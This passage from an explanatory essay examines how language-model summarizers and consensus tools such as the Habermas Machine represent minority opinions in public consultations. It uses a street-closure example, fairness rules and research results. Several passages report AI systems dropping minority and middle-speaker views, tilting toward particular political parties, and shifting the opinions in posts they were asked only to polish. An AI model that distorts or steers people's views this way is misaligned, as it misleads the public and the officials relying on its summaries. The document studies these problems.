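For two of the questions, on tariffs and on AI, the researchers used 1,000 new opinions each to compare how well the summaries represented minority and non-minority opinions. They did this separately for the two barely overlapping minorities described earlier, the self-described dissenters and the outliers that the software picked out. As a control, they also treated randomly chosen opinions as a minority.

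| Who counted as the minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who said they differed from most Americans | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Outliers | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |
| A random group | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The gap is the average representativeness score of everyone else minus the minority's average. The outliers' gap also appeared when the researchers repeated the test on all ten questions with 300 opinions per question. It averaged 0.036 and was between 0.031 and 0.040 for all 18 models.

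These gaps look tiny, but the scale makes them look smaller than they are. To combine the ratings with the comparisons, the researchers stretched the 1-to-5 scale so that it ran from −1 to 7, then squeezed that into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{rating} + 1}{8}$$

A rating of 1 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75, so a gap of 0.04 is about a third of a point on the scale that people used, and 0.08 is almost two thirds. The average outlier gap of 0.036 is half the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. By this measure, having an unusual opinion is about as bad for a participant as getting a substantially worse summarizer.

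### Which minority the outlier factor finds

Which views count as outliers depends on the exact definition of density in the formula given earlier. Number the $k$ texts nearest to $x$ from 1 to $k$. For neighbour number $i$, let $r_i$ be the larger of two distances: the one from $x$ to that neighbour, and the one from that neighbour to its own $k$-th nearest text. Then

$$\text{density around } x = \frac{k}{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k}$$

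In words, take the average of these distances and turn it upside down, so that short distances give a high density.

Suppose the twelve parking objections on Mill Street lie 0.2 apart from one another and 1.0 from the nearest ordinary comments, which lie 0.4 apart. If $k = 5$, all five nearest neighbours of a parking objection are other parking objections. They have the same density as it does, so its outlier factor is exactly 1 and the software does not flag it as unusual.

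If $k = 20$, as in the study, a parking objection has only 11 others like it, and its remaining 9 neighbours are ordinary comments. Its 20th neighbour is now 1.0 away, and the same is true of the other parking objections. Every $r_i$ is therefore 1.0, and the density is 1. The ordinary comments have a density of $1/0.4 = 2.5$. The outlier factor is

$$\frac{11 \times 1 + 9 \times 2.5}{20} \approx 1.7$$

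and the objection stands out.

But the study had 1,000 opinions on each question. If 60 people (6%) had made the same objection in similar words, each would have had 20 close neighbours who agreed, so most of them would have been scored as ordinary. The outlier factor is good at finding one-of-a-kind opinions, and self-report finds people who feel they are in a minority. Neither reliably finds a small group with a shared, concrete objection, which is the kind of minority a council most needs to hear from. The gaps in the table may be larger or smaller for such a group.

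### How much the gaps prove

The scores come from DeliberationJudge, which predicts people's ratings only roughly. Its overall correlation with those ratings was about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The next best model compared, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20. For representativeness alone, DeliberationJudge's correlation was 0.50, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. Some of the rest is probably personal taste that no judge could predict. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed.

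A weak judge can still detect a small gap because random errors mostly cancel out in an average over a hundred or more opinions, but a systematic error would remain. Unusual opinions were almost by definition rare in the judge's training data, and the judge may give a low score to any opinion that the summary covers in different words. The random control shows that the gap isn't an artefact of comparing a small group with a large one, but it doesn't rule out this kind of error, because a random group contains mostly ordinary opinions, which the judge scores accurately.

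The 4,500 people who rated summaries also wrote opinions, so one could check whether the outliers among them gave lower ratings. I would trust that result more than the judge's, even with a smaller sample.

Even if the gap is real, it isn't obviously a fault. A summary that gives more space to common views will represent a typical person better than an unusual one, and some outliers are jokes or off-topic answers that it should leave out. Others may be barely unusual, since the top-tenth rule finds outliers in any group. The average gap of 0.04 also doesn't show whether every outlier lost a little detail or most lost nothing and a few were left out entirely. The second would be much worse for Mill Street.

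The prompt was also plain, asking for "an overall summary of the comments" and telling the model not to mention the number of participants. It did not ask for minority views. The results therefore describe what models do by default, and better instructions might narrow the gap.

All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are far more capable. I doubt that capability alone has eliminated the outlier gap, because it was nearly the same for a model small enough to run on a phone as for the best models of that year. This is an extrapolation, so anyone relying on a newer model would need to rerun the comparison to check.

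### Speaking in the middle

An opinion's position in the input may also affect whether it reaches the summary, but the evidence conflicts. Deas and McKeown found that every model drew most heavily on the first passage, though the effect was weakest in GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. An early abstract of the DeliberationBank paper reported a bias from input order. The current version tests two models, GPT-5-mini and a mid-sized Qwen3, on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and finds no consistent effect.

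Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, found a strong effect for most models. They took 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006, and had five models summarize each debate. To find out which speakers a summary included, they had a different model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from it, then scored the reconstruction against the original speech. Three experts checked 30 reconstructions and judged 96% of them accurate.

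Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured speakers near the end and left out many in the middle. Speaking order had only a mild effect on GPT-5.

The conflict with DeliberationBank may come from what each study measured. In a list of 1,000 survey answers, somebody else has usually made the same point, so if the model overlooks comment 500, comment 30 may still get that view into the summary, and the score doesn't drop. In the parliamentary study, the summary had to credit the point to the right speaker, so a colleague's similar speech didn't help. A rare opinion is also lost if the model overlooks it, because nobody else has expressed it. An order effect on rare opinions could therefore exist in DeliberationBank without showing up in the average score, which common opinions dominate.

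Cunningham and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. The simple one was to add an instruction to give all speakers equal attention. The other was to summarize in stages. The model first summarized each speech separately under fixed headings, including the issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combined all the issues into one text, all the positions into another, and so on, and wrote the final summary from these. The curves that the researchers fitted to their data imply the following scores, where 1 would be a perfect match:

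| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, single step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to give equal attention | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, single step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, told to give equal attention | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, in stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

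The instruction did not reduce the order bias in any of the five models, and it made GPT-5's summaries worse for everyone. Working in stages did reduce the bias, partly by representing the middle speakers better and partly by representing the first less well. Combining the speeches by theme seems to matter, because the bias in the Claude models did not change significantly when they wrote the final text directly from the separate speech summaries.

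Staging did little to reduce two other biases, one of them against speakers of languages with less text online. These speakers scored lower even when the model worked from the Parliament's official English translations. The researchers suspect that some of those translations had already lost detail, because translators often worked through a third language. The scoring method is also less reliable for these languages, so part of the gap may be measurement error.

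The other bias was political. The Claude models favoured left-of-centre parties, mostly by leaving out more of what the other parties had said rather than by misquoting them. Phi-4 showed a similar tilt, but only after staging. Before that, it had dropped so many speakers because of when they spoke that the researchers couldn't detect any difference between parties. A council that fixes one cause of missing opinions should therefore check again for others that the first one was hiding.

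## How much space a small group should get

Even without these biases, a summarizer would have to decide how much space to give each view. The Mill Street council has 300 words to summarize 200 submissions. It could divide the space by how many people hold each position, give every position equal space, mention each distinct argument once, or give extra weight to the people most affected.

Suppose the 118 supporters make six distinct arguments between them, the 58 plain opponents make three, and each smaller group makes one. The four people who blame an ethnic group take no side on the closure. Before the council leaves anything out as false or hateful, the rules give each group this many words:

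| Group | By headcount | Equally by side | One mention per argument | Triple weight for parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 supporters | 177 | 150 | 150 | 158 |
| 58 plain opponents | 87 | 112 | 75 | 78 |
| 12 parking objectors | 18 | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| 8 worried about fire engines | 12 | 15 | 25 | 11 |
| 4 who blame an ethnic group | 6 | 0 | 25 | 5 |

The parking objection takes only twelve words: "Twelve residents object that the closure would remove the only step-free parking." Every rule allows enough space for that sentence on a 300-word page, but on a 100-word page each allowance falls to a third, and only the triple weight still allows enough.

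### The case for and against each rule

Giving each group space in proportion to its size treats all participants alike, and nobody has to judge which views deserve attention. The main weakness of this method is that it rewards repetition. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two thirds of a product's reviews are positive and mostly make the same two points, while the negative third makes four different ones. A proportional summary has to repeat a positive point to fill the positive reviews' share.

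Allocating space by headcount also favors whoever can supply more people. If the council counted each of the 60 copied letters as a person, the parking objectors' share would fall from 18 words to 14. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, simulated polls in which software chose the arguments each voter saw. When a faction flooded the poll with submissions giving the same reasons, the share of available reasons that voters saw fell from 81% to 34%. With an adjustment for the number of authors, it fell only to 44%.

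Giving each position equal space helps undecided readers and stops a group from losing out merely because it is small. *Fairness for Whom?* (Shandilya, Dash and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the principle that justice should redress undeserved inequalities. Few people in any town need step-free parking, so the group would be small however strong its case. But the result depends on how the council divides views into positions. If it treated each row of the table as a position, each would get 60 words, and the four people who blame an ethnic group would get as much space as the 118 supporters.

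Giving each argument one mention suits a council that wants to hear every reason once, and copied letters gain nothing from it. Li and colleagues propose a related measure, Equal Coverage, which compares how well a summary covers each group's submissions:

$$\text{unfairness} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p - p_k|$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, $p$ is the chance that a random sentence of the summary covers a random submission, and $p_k$ is the same chance for a submission from group $k$. A group needs more sentences if its members give varied reasons. Size alone doesn't require more, because one sentence can cover a hundred people who agree.

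Li and colleagues tested Equal Coverage on 25 summaries of product reviews for which it and proportional sharing gave different results. Human ratings matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and proportional sharing in 8. But the raters first had to list every unique opinion in the reviews, which may have encouraged them to look for missing opinions and pay less attention to how many people held each one.

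This rule is hard to apply because somebody has to decide which arguments are distinct. If "safer for children" and "safer for cyclists" count separately, the supporters get an extra mention. Syed and colleagues found that covering more of the reasons conflicts with reflecting the number of endorsers, and they treat the choice between them as a matter of policy. Readers' judgements don't settle that choice either. Shandilya and colleagues had six people judge summaries of tweets about the 2016 US election and the MeToo movement. Whether these people judged by the groups represented or by the opinions covered depended on the topic.

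The most affected people on Mill Street have a case for extra weight, because supporters would gain a pleasanter street while some of the 12 parking objectors might lose access to it. Extra weight is easy to implement, since the definition of fairness that Zhang and colleagues use lets the user set any target share for each group, but the data don't show what the weight should be. With a weight of ten, the 12 objectors would get 117 words and the 118 supporters 115. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) warn in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* that one very disadvantaged group can similarly dominate the whole selection under rules that put the worst-off first. The council can avoid picking a weight by using need to decide which points must appear and another rule to decide their length.

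### Justified representation

Voting theorists have a more precise way to say when a selection neglects a group. Suppose $n$ people each approve some statements from a large pool, and the summary will contain $k$ of them. The summary satisfies *justified representation* if it passes this test:

> In every group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve the same statement, at least one member approves a statement in the summary.

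The threshold $n/k$ is the number of people per statement if the council shared the statements out equally. With 200 people and 10 statements it is 20, so the rule does not protect the 12 parking objectors. The list would need at least 17 statements to protect them. A list of 25 would also protect the 8 people who are wrong about fire engines, and a list of 50 would protect the 4 who blame an ethnic group, because the test does not depend on the merit of a view. Whoever sets the length of the summary therefore decides which minorities the rule protects, perhaps without realising it.

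The test counts everyone who approves a statement, including people who didn't write it. If the council asked all 200 residents about step-free parking and 8 of the others agreed, the group would reach 20 and qualify even with 10 statements. A vote like the one in Polis can therefore protect a point that few people thought to raise.

The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. If even one of the twelve approves "Keep Mill Street open to cars", a list that includes that statement passes the test for their group, even if it doesn't mention the parking.

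Hafid and colleagues tested several rules for selecting opinions, using opinions about protest that Americans had written and voted on. Software predicted the missing votes. On the more divisive questions, picking the most popular opinions left no fewer people without an opinion they approved than picking at random. Rules based on justified representation did best when the list had two or three opinions. With somewhat longer lists, a rule that sought varied opinions sometimes did better. The researchers also note that justified representation can ignore a novel opinion if few people approve it.

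### Counting words instead of statements

Fixing the number of statements puts small groups at a disadvantage even when their point is short. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, therefore limit total length instead. A group of $x$ out of $n$ people controls $x/n$ of the words. *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* (2026) describes the same principle for town budgets, where a group's share of the money should match its share of the voters.

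If the page has $B$ words, a statement of $c$ words needs this many supporters, rounded up:

$$\text{supporters needed} = \frac{c \times n}{B}$$

The twelve-word parking sentence needs $12 \times 200 / 300 = 8$ supporters, so the twelve objectors are more than enough. If the same page were filled with ten statements of 30 words each, the objectors would be guaranteed no space. A council that wants to protect small groups should therefore limit the total length and let individual statements vary in length.

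### Generative social choice

In an ordinary vote, people choose from a fixed list. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write the options as well. Unlike the Habermas Machine, which drafts one statement for a whole group, their method produces several statements that may conflict. It works in rounds:

1. The model writes a statement intended to win strong agreement from some $n/k$ of the people.
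2. It predicts how each person would rate the statement.
3. The program adds the statement to the list and sets aside the $n/k$ people with the highest predicted ratings.
4. It repeats these steps with everyone else until it has $k$ statements.

Fish and colleagues proved that if the model performed both of its tasks perfectly, the list would satisfy a stricter condition, *balanced justified representation*. This condition assigns each person to one statement on the list, with equal numbers for each statement. The list fails if at least $n/k$ people would all rate some statement not on the list at or above a certain level, and all rate their assigned statements below that level.

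Using ratings closes the loophole described above. Suppose the list has 20 statements, and the twelve objectors give the parking sentence top marks but "Keep Mill Street open to cars" only a middling rating. A list that left out the parking sentence and included nothing else that any of them gave top marks would now fail, because ten people are enough to reach the threshold. It also matters that each statement represents an equal number of people, because the basic test allows a list of three statements to give two to a third of the people and leave the other two thirds with one. With 10 statements for Mill Street, each would represent 20 people, so the supporters would get about six.

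*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) called this the only method so far with provable guarantees of representation. But real models make mistakes, so the guarantee holds only approximately. GPT-4o's predictions of how people would rate statements about abortion were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The model also had trouble finding groups of people who might agree, and the researchers used a clustering program for that step.

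In August 2024, researchers surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and had an AI system write five statements from the answers. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort but favoured legal abortion in cases of special hardship. Another 100 residents then rated these statements and five that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt. Within each set, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximise ratings. With the system's statements, 84 of the 100 people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one felt less than "well" represented. With the single-prompt statements, the figures were 78 and three.

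That advantage is small and comes from one trial on one topic. The people closest to being left out were five who gave top marks to a statement from the other list that would criminalise abortion in all cases, and who rated their assigned statement lower. With five statements for 100 people, the threshold was 20, so the condition allowed the system to leave these five out.

Processing submissions in small batches can also undermine the guarantee. Fish and colleagues proved that no procedure can promise representation in every case if the model reads too few people at a time. For 200 people and 10 statements, reading at most 18 people at once is too few. In a small batch, a statement that suits only the people in it can look as good as one that suits everyone. The proof relies on contrived cases. If people's opinions follow some pattern, the researchers show that large enough random samples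 will do, and the size required need not grow with the population.

Boehmer and colleagues built a version called PROSE that uses a word limit. It first looks for statements that people would rate very highly, adds one if it has enough supporters to justify its length, and gradually accepts lower ratings. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 participants in a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. For Bowling Green, PROSE's statements had an average rating of 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for statements GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt. The lowest quarter of ratings went up to 2 with the single prompt and 3 with PROSE.

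PROSE also beat a version limited to five statements of any length, even though that version's summaries were two to three times longer. The difference could be due to chance on one of the four datasets, but on the other three it supports limiting the number of words instead of the number of statements.

However, GPT-4o both wrote the statements and produced these ratings, though the researchers used a different prompt for the scoring. By the same ratings, 5% to 19% of the alternative statements they checked still showed a violation of the fairness condition, compared with 13% to 65% for the single prompt.

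### Auditing a list of questions

A council can also check a finished text for neglected groups, no matter how the text was written. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) presents such an audit for deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public discusses an issue in small groups and then questions experts. Participants propose far more questions than the experts have time to answer.

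The audit looks for the largest group whose members would all prefer some omitted question to everything on the list, then divides the group's size by $n/k$, the number of participants per place on the list. A score below 1 means the list satisfies justified representation. One session on US electoral reform had 57 people and eight places, so the threshold was about seven. The largest such group had six people under the moderator's list, for a score of 0.84, and three under the best possible selection from the participants' own questions, for a score of 0.42.

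De and colleagues audited 12 past sessions from three polls. Averaging their results across sessions gives:

| Source of the questions | Average score | Sessions scoring above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.25 | 12 |
| Moderator's choice | 1.10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, average of 100 attempts | 0.82 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 attempts | 0.44 | 0 |
| Best selection of participants' questions | 0.37 | 0 |

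The moderators did worst in a 2023 session on AI chatbots, where their list neglected a group of about 60 of the 293 people. GPT-4o's typical list beat the moderator's in 10 of the 12 sessions. Its quality varied, so generating many lists and keeping the one with the best audit score improved the results considerably. The participants' own questions did nearly as well or better in most sessions, and participants can recognise those questions as theirs.

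The audit uses the embedding of the one question linked to each participant to estimate what that person wants. It assumes that people prefer questions with embeddings similar to that one, but nobody asked the participants whether this was true. Moderators may also have had good reasons for their choices, such as picking questions that the experts could answer.

When used on opinions, the audit could also count an opponent as represented by a supporter's statement, because "Close Mill Street" and "Don't close Mill Street" differ by one word and may have similar embeddings. The council should sort submissions by stance before running the audit.

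### Combining beliefs before writing

Most summarizers select what to include while they write, which makes the selection hard to inspect. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* separates selection from writing, using film reviews.

First, a model reads each review and records its verdict on up to seven aspects, such as plot, pacing and performances. Next, a program considers every possible combination of verdicts and measures how far each one is from the individual reviews:

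$$D(\omega) = f\big(d(\omega, K_1), \dots, d(\omega, K_n)\big)$$

Here $\omega$ is a possible combination, $K_i$ is the set of verdicts in review $i$, $d$ measures how much the two disagree, and $f$ combines the $n$ disagreements into one number. The program chooses the combination with the smallest number and averages any that tie. A language model then turns each merged verdict into a sentence and the sentences into a paragraph, without seeing the reviews.

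The choice of $f$ matters a lot for minorities. Suppose the council records two yes-or-no beliefs, whether to close the street and whether to keep step-free parking, and $f$ simply adds up the disagreements. On the closure, 118 people say yes and 78 say no. On parking, 12 say yes and nobody says no. If silence counts as no disagreement, the combination with the least disagreement is to close the street and keep the parking. This includes the parking request, which few people made but nobody opposed, and omits the 78 people's opposition to the closure. A record used to report opinion therefore has to keep the split on each question as well as the winning answer.

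If the list of aspects doesn't include parking, the objection disappears in the first step, as it would in key point analysis.

In the experiments, GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including whether they preserved disagreements. The main baseline was a prompt that asked the model to fuse all the reviews directly. Merging beliefs first raised the disagreement score of a small Llama model from 1.18 to 6.42, and that of a larger one from 3.25 to 6.79. It made little difference to two Qwen models. With GPT-5, merging first and then using the fusion prompt scored 5.35, compared with 6.66 for the prompt alone.

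The method thus helped weak models preserve disagreement, but it did not help the strongest one. For a council using a current model, the method's main benefit is probably the record it creates. An official can look up whether the parking objection was extracted and what happened to it when the program merged the beliefs.

### False balance

The most common objection to giving small groups extra space is that it creates *false balance*, making two positions look evenly matched when they aren't. Boehmer and colleagues describe ten people, nine of whom hold one opinion and one the opposite. Without the equal-assignment rule, two statements of equal length would satisfy justified representation, but the researchers say readers could find the result "highly misleading". Their stricter condition gives the majority opinion nine tenths of the space.

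*Beyond Lower Quota* (2026) addresses the same worry by capping representation. It starts from the idea that the supporters of a selected statement shouldn't all get more statements they approve of than their proportional share, rounded up. With 10 statements for Mill Street, the 12 parking objectors are entitled to 0.6 of a statement, which rounds up to one, so two statements about step-free parking would exceed the limit.

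Li and colleagues reply that a summary can use words such as "most" or "a few" to show how common a view is, so it doesn't have to give each view space in proportion to its support. Exact counts do this better. A summary can give equal space to "118 residents support the closure" and "12 would lose step-free parking" without suggesting that the two groups are the same size.

The reply is convincing for people who read the counts, but some will skim and judge how common a view is by how much space it gets. Li and colleagues asked their raters whether summaries were fair, which doesn't show whether the raters could tell how many reviewers held each view. The council could test whether counts help by giving some residents a draft with counts and others the same draft without them, then asking both groups what share of people opposed the closure.

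Counts also let the council combine the rules. It could give each of the twelve arguments a twelve-word sentence that begins with a number, which takes 144 words, and divide the other 156 by headcount. The parking objectors would get about 21 words and the supporters about 164. If the council left out an argument because it was false or hateful, it could divide the freed words among the rest in the same way.

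## Merging dissent into one group statement

A council with enough space can print the parking objection as a separate sentence. But supporters and opponents are both supposed to endorse the whole of a group statement, so its writer usually has to merge their views. The best-tested tool for this is the Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with more than 5,000 people in the UK. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

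### How the Habermas Machine works

A group of about five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to each other.

1. Each person privately writes an opinion, which takes about five minutes and averages 65 words.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
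4. The program runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings and keeps the winner.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners. The real people rank these, and a second election picks the initial statement.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The system writes revised statements using the opinions, the critiques and the initial statement, and the group ranks them again.

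Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other one wins, and a further rule settles cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers made one participant in each of 75 groups a mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. They also preferred the revised statements to the initial ones in about two thirds of final choices. In a separate experiment, people preferred revisions that used their critiques to revisions that ignored them, so they weren't just choosing the latest text.

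### How much weight dissenters got

To measure the minority's influence, Tessler and colleagues compared the embeddings of the opinions and the group statements. For each question they also embedded a sentence that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed. The line between these two points serves as a scale, and each text gets a position on it. If $y$ and $n$ are the embeddings of the "yes" and "no" sentences and $t$ is the embedding of the text, we can write the position as

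$$\text{position of } t = \frac{(t - n)\cdot(y - n)}{\lVert y - n \rVert^2}$$

which is 0 for the "no" sentence and 1 for the "yes" sentence. The researchers then treated each group statement as a weighted average of its members' opinions:

$$\text{position of statement} \approx w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_5 p_5$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of person $i$'s opinion, and the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The minority's weight is the total weight of the people who started on the smaller side.

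Suppose four people have opinions at 0.8 and a fifth has one at 0.3. If everyone had equal weight, the group statement would be at 0.70. If the statement is at 0.65, the dissenter has a weight of 0.3, because $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.65$. The researchers fitted the weights across many groups with the same split, then averaged over the splits.

Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which matched the minority's average share of 29%, and 0.36 in the revised statements. The weight probably rose because the first draft appeals to the majority, dissenters criticise it, and the revision moves towards their views. A council that merges written submissions in one pass has no critiques to work from, so it shouldn't expect the higher figure.

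These weights show how far a statement leans towards yes or no, but not whether it includes anyone's reasons. If a draft changes from "Close Mill Street" to "Close Mill Street if residents' concerns can be met", it moves towards the opponents, and the measure counts this as influence by the parking objectors even though the text doesn't mention parking. It also counts as part of the majority a resident who would support the closure if the parking stayed, so it can't detect whether the statement keeps that condition.

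The 155 outside raters gave a more direct test of the statements' content. They thought the machine's statements were clearer than the human mediators' and captured the majority view better, but they saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority view. That could mean both usually included it or both often left it out. The comparison also doesn't cover the revised statements, in which minorities had the most influence, because the human mediators had no critique round.

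Participants' own opinions also moved, more often towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. These figures understate the pull towards the majority. If people switched sides at random, the minority would grow more often, because in a group split four to one, four people can leave the majority and only one can join it. The dissenters may have heard good arguments, or they may have given in. Groups whose statements leaned more towards the majority did not move further in that direction, which is some evidence against the idea that dissenters gave in because the majority view was repeated to them.

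### From five people to two hundred

In a group of five, a minority is at least a fifth of the people, so the experiments didn't directly test how the machine treats a view held by 1%, or by the 6% on Mill Street who need the parking. The researchers also vetted their questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, so the results provide little evidence about how it treats hateful opinions. The machine doesn't check facts, so it could merge the fire-engine mistake into the statement.

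A small group has little power in the elections. If 118 supporters slightly prefer "Close Mill Street" to "Close Mill Street and keep the step-free parking", the shorter version wins however strongly the twelve feel, because a ranking records only the order of a person's preferences. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) defend rankings on the grounds that people could exaggerate to exploit a system that measured strength of feeling. Researchers tried several other rules in an earlier version of the machine, including one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant. On Mill Street, that rule could give control of the text to the people who blame an ethnic group.

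Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the machine gives minorities influence only on average, and that the Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, the insulting statement wins.

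They propose a guarantee called the *proportional veto core*. A group $T$ of the $n$ participants can block a statement if there is a set of candidates that all of them prefer to it, and

$$\text{that set's share of all candidates} > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n}$$

The twelve parking objectors are 6% of the residents, so they can block a candidate only if they all prefer more than 94% of the candidates to it. With 16 candidates they can't block any, because even the one they all like least has only 15 others above it, or 93.75%. With 17 they can block that one. Two people, or 1% of the residents, would need 101 candidates to do the same.

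To find a statement that nobody can block, the system generates many candidates, then asks randomly chosen people, one after another, to strike out their least favourite until one is left. The number of candidates needed to meet a slightly looser version of the guarantee with high probability doesn't grow with the population. Chooi and colleagues have tested this only on preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people. In those tests, the Schulze method sometimes picked statements that a group of voters was entitled to block. Statements that a language model wrote to find common ground did well, unless the model was poorly matched to the population.

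A veto helps when most drafts are acceptable and a few are bad. If nine tenths of the drafts reduce the parking objection to "access concerns", the twelve can't block them, because too few drafts are better. Generating more drafts may not help either. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applied the machine's method with a small Gemma model and scored the results with an egalitarian measure of how well they fit participants' opinions. The scores did not clearly improve as the number of drafts rose from 1 to 50.

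Letting participants add what is missing may work better. In *Habermolt* (2026), each person has an AI representative that can read all the opinions and submit a candidate statement if it judges that an important position is absent. A parking objector's representative could therefore submit a statement that includes the condition, though that statement would still have to win the election.

In their follow-up essay, Tessler and colleagues suggest merging statements in stages for large groups. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then merge the statements in clusters of ten until one was left. Participants could inspect the text at every stage, which would make errors easier to find. But a point raised at only one table has to make it through three stages, the table's own agreement and two rounds of merging. If each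 stage keeps it half the time, it has a one in eight chance of reaching the final text.

### What agreement can hide

All 200 Mill Street residents might endorse the statement "We want a street that is safe and accessible for everyone". No other statement could get more endorsements, but this one would hide the disagreement that the council asked about.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue against using language models in formal democratic decisions, partly because generated statements can be vague enough to obscure disagreement and summaries can miss rare but important points. They also think some parts of democracy, including direct engagement with opponents, are valuable in themselves, so automating them loses something even if the resulting text is excellent. And when people have conflicting interests and unequal power, those who lose need a fair procedure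 they can inspect. An outvoted minority can't trace how a language model arrived at a sentence the way it can check a vote by asking for a recount. Lazar and Manuali do see a use for these models in informal public life, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account.

The builders answer the charge of vagueness by saying that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. The 2024 paper suggests that people may endorse a text as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". The 2026 essay adds that a statement can take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". This is a good answer for a system instructed to write in that form. But training a system to maximise endorsement doesn't specifically reward it for mentioning Y, and the essay concedes that in large groups such a system might produce short, bland statements.

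In two thirds of rounds, participants said that the final group opinion expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. This doesn't show that dissenters felt this way. They made up only 29% of the average divided group, so the figure could be that high even if none of them did.

The argument about inspection is strongest when the statement is the decision. Tessler and colleagues say in the essay that the machine's outputs are proposals, which participants can criticise, revise or reject. They also suggest letting people see and correct the machine's predictions of their rankings. This would help on Mill Street, where the model might mistake a parking objector for someone who opposes the closure under any conditions. If residents then voted on the final text, the vote could be inspected even though the drafting could not.

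Other critics object that the machine replaces exchange between people. In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra calls it a potential "consensus machine" and compares its users to people isolated in pods. He notes that the experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's related argument that consensus in Habermas's theory is a precondition for the right kind of discussion, and that a system that treats consensus as the goal therefore departs from the philosopher it is named after.

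The builders accept that private mediation loses non-verbal cues and the chance to form relationships, but it spares people the pressure of speaking in front of others. In their surveys, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. In the 2024 experiments, agreement rose by about eight percentage points in groups mediated by the machine but did not change in groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator.

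Reading five paragraphs is not equivalent to having a conversation, though, so this comparison doesn't show that the machine does better than discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested having participants reflect on the issue privately with an AI's guidance before discussing it with each other. Discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme opinions in every group, by 0.37 points on the study's scale with no preparation, 0.45 with a non-interactive version and 0.56 with the AI. People can therefore move closer together by talking, and an AI can help without writing the group's opinion for them.

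How much this objection matters depends on what the AI replaces. A citizens' assembly that stops meeting in person would lose a lot. The Mill Street residents were never going to meet, so the AI would mostly replace an official writing a report.

### How a small bias can grow

People who read a merged statement may revise their opinions in response, so if the AI leans slightly in one direction, repeated rounds can magnify the effect. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this process on social networks. They asked nine language models to improve posts about contested topics without changing their meaning, but the models still shifted the opinions the posts expressed. Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism.

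The researchers then built a mathematical model in which opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In each round, people combine their original opinion with the opinions they see around them:

$$\text{new opinion} = \lambda \times \text{original opinion} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{average opinion seen}$$

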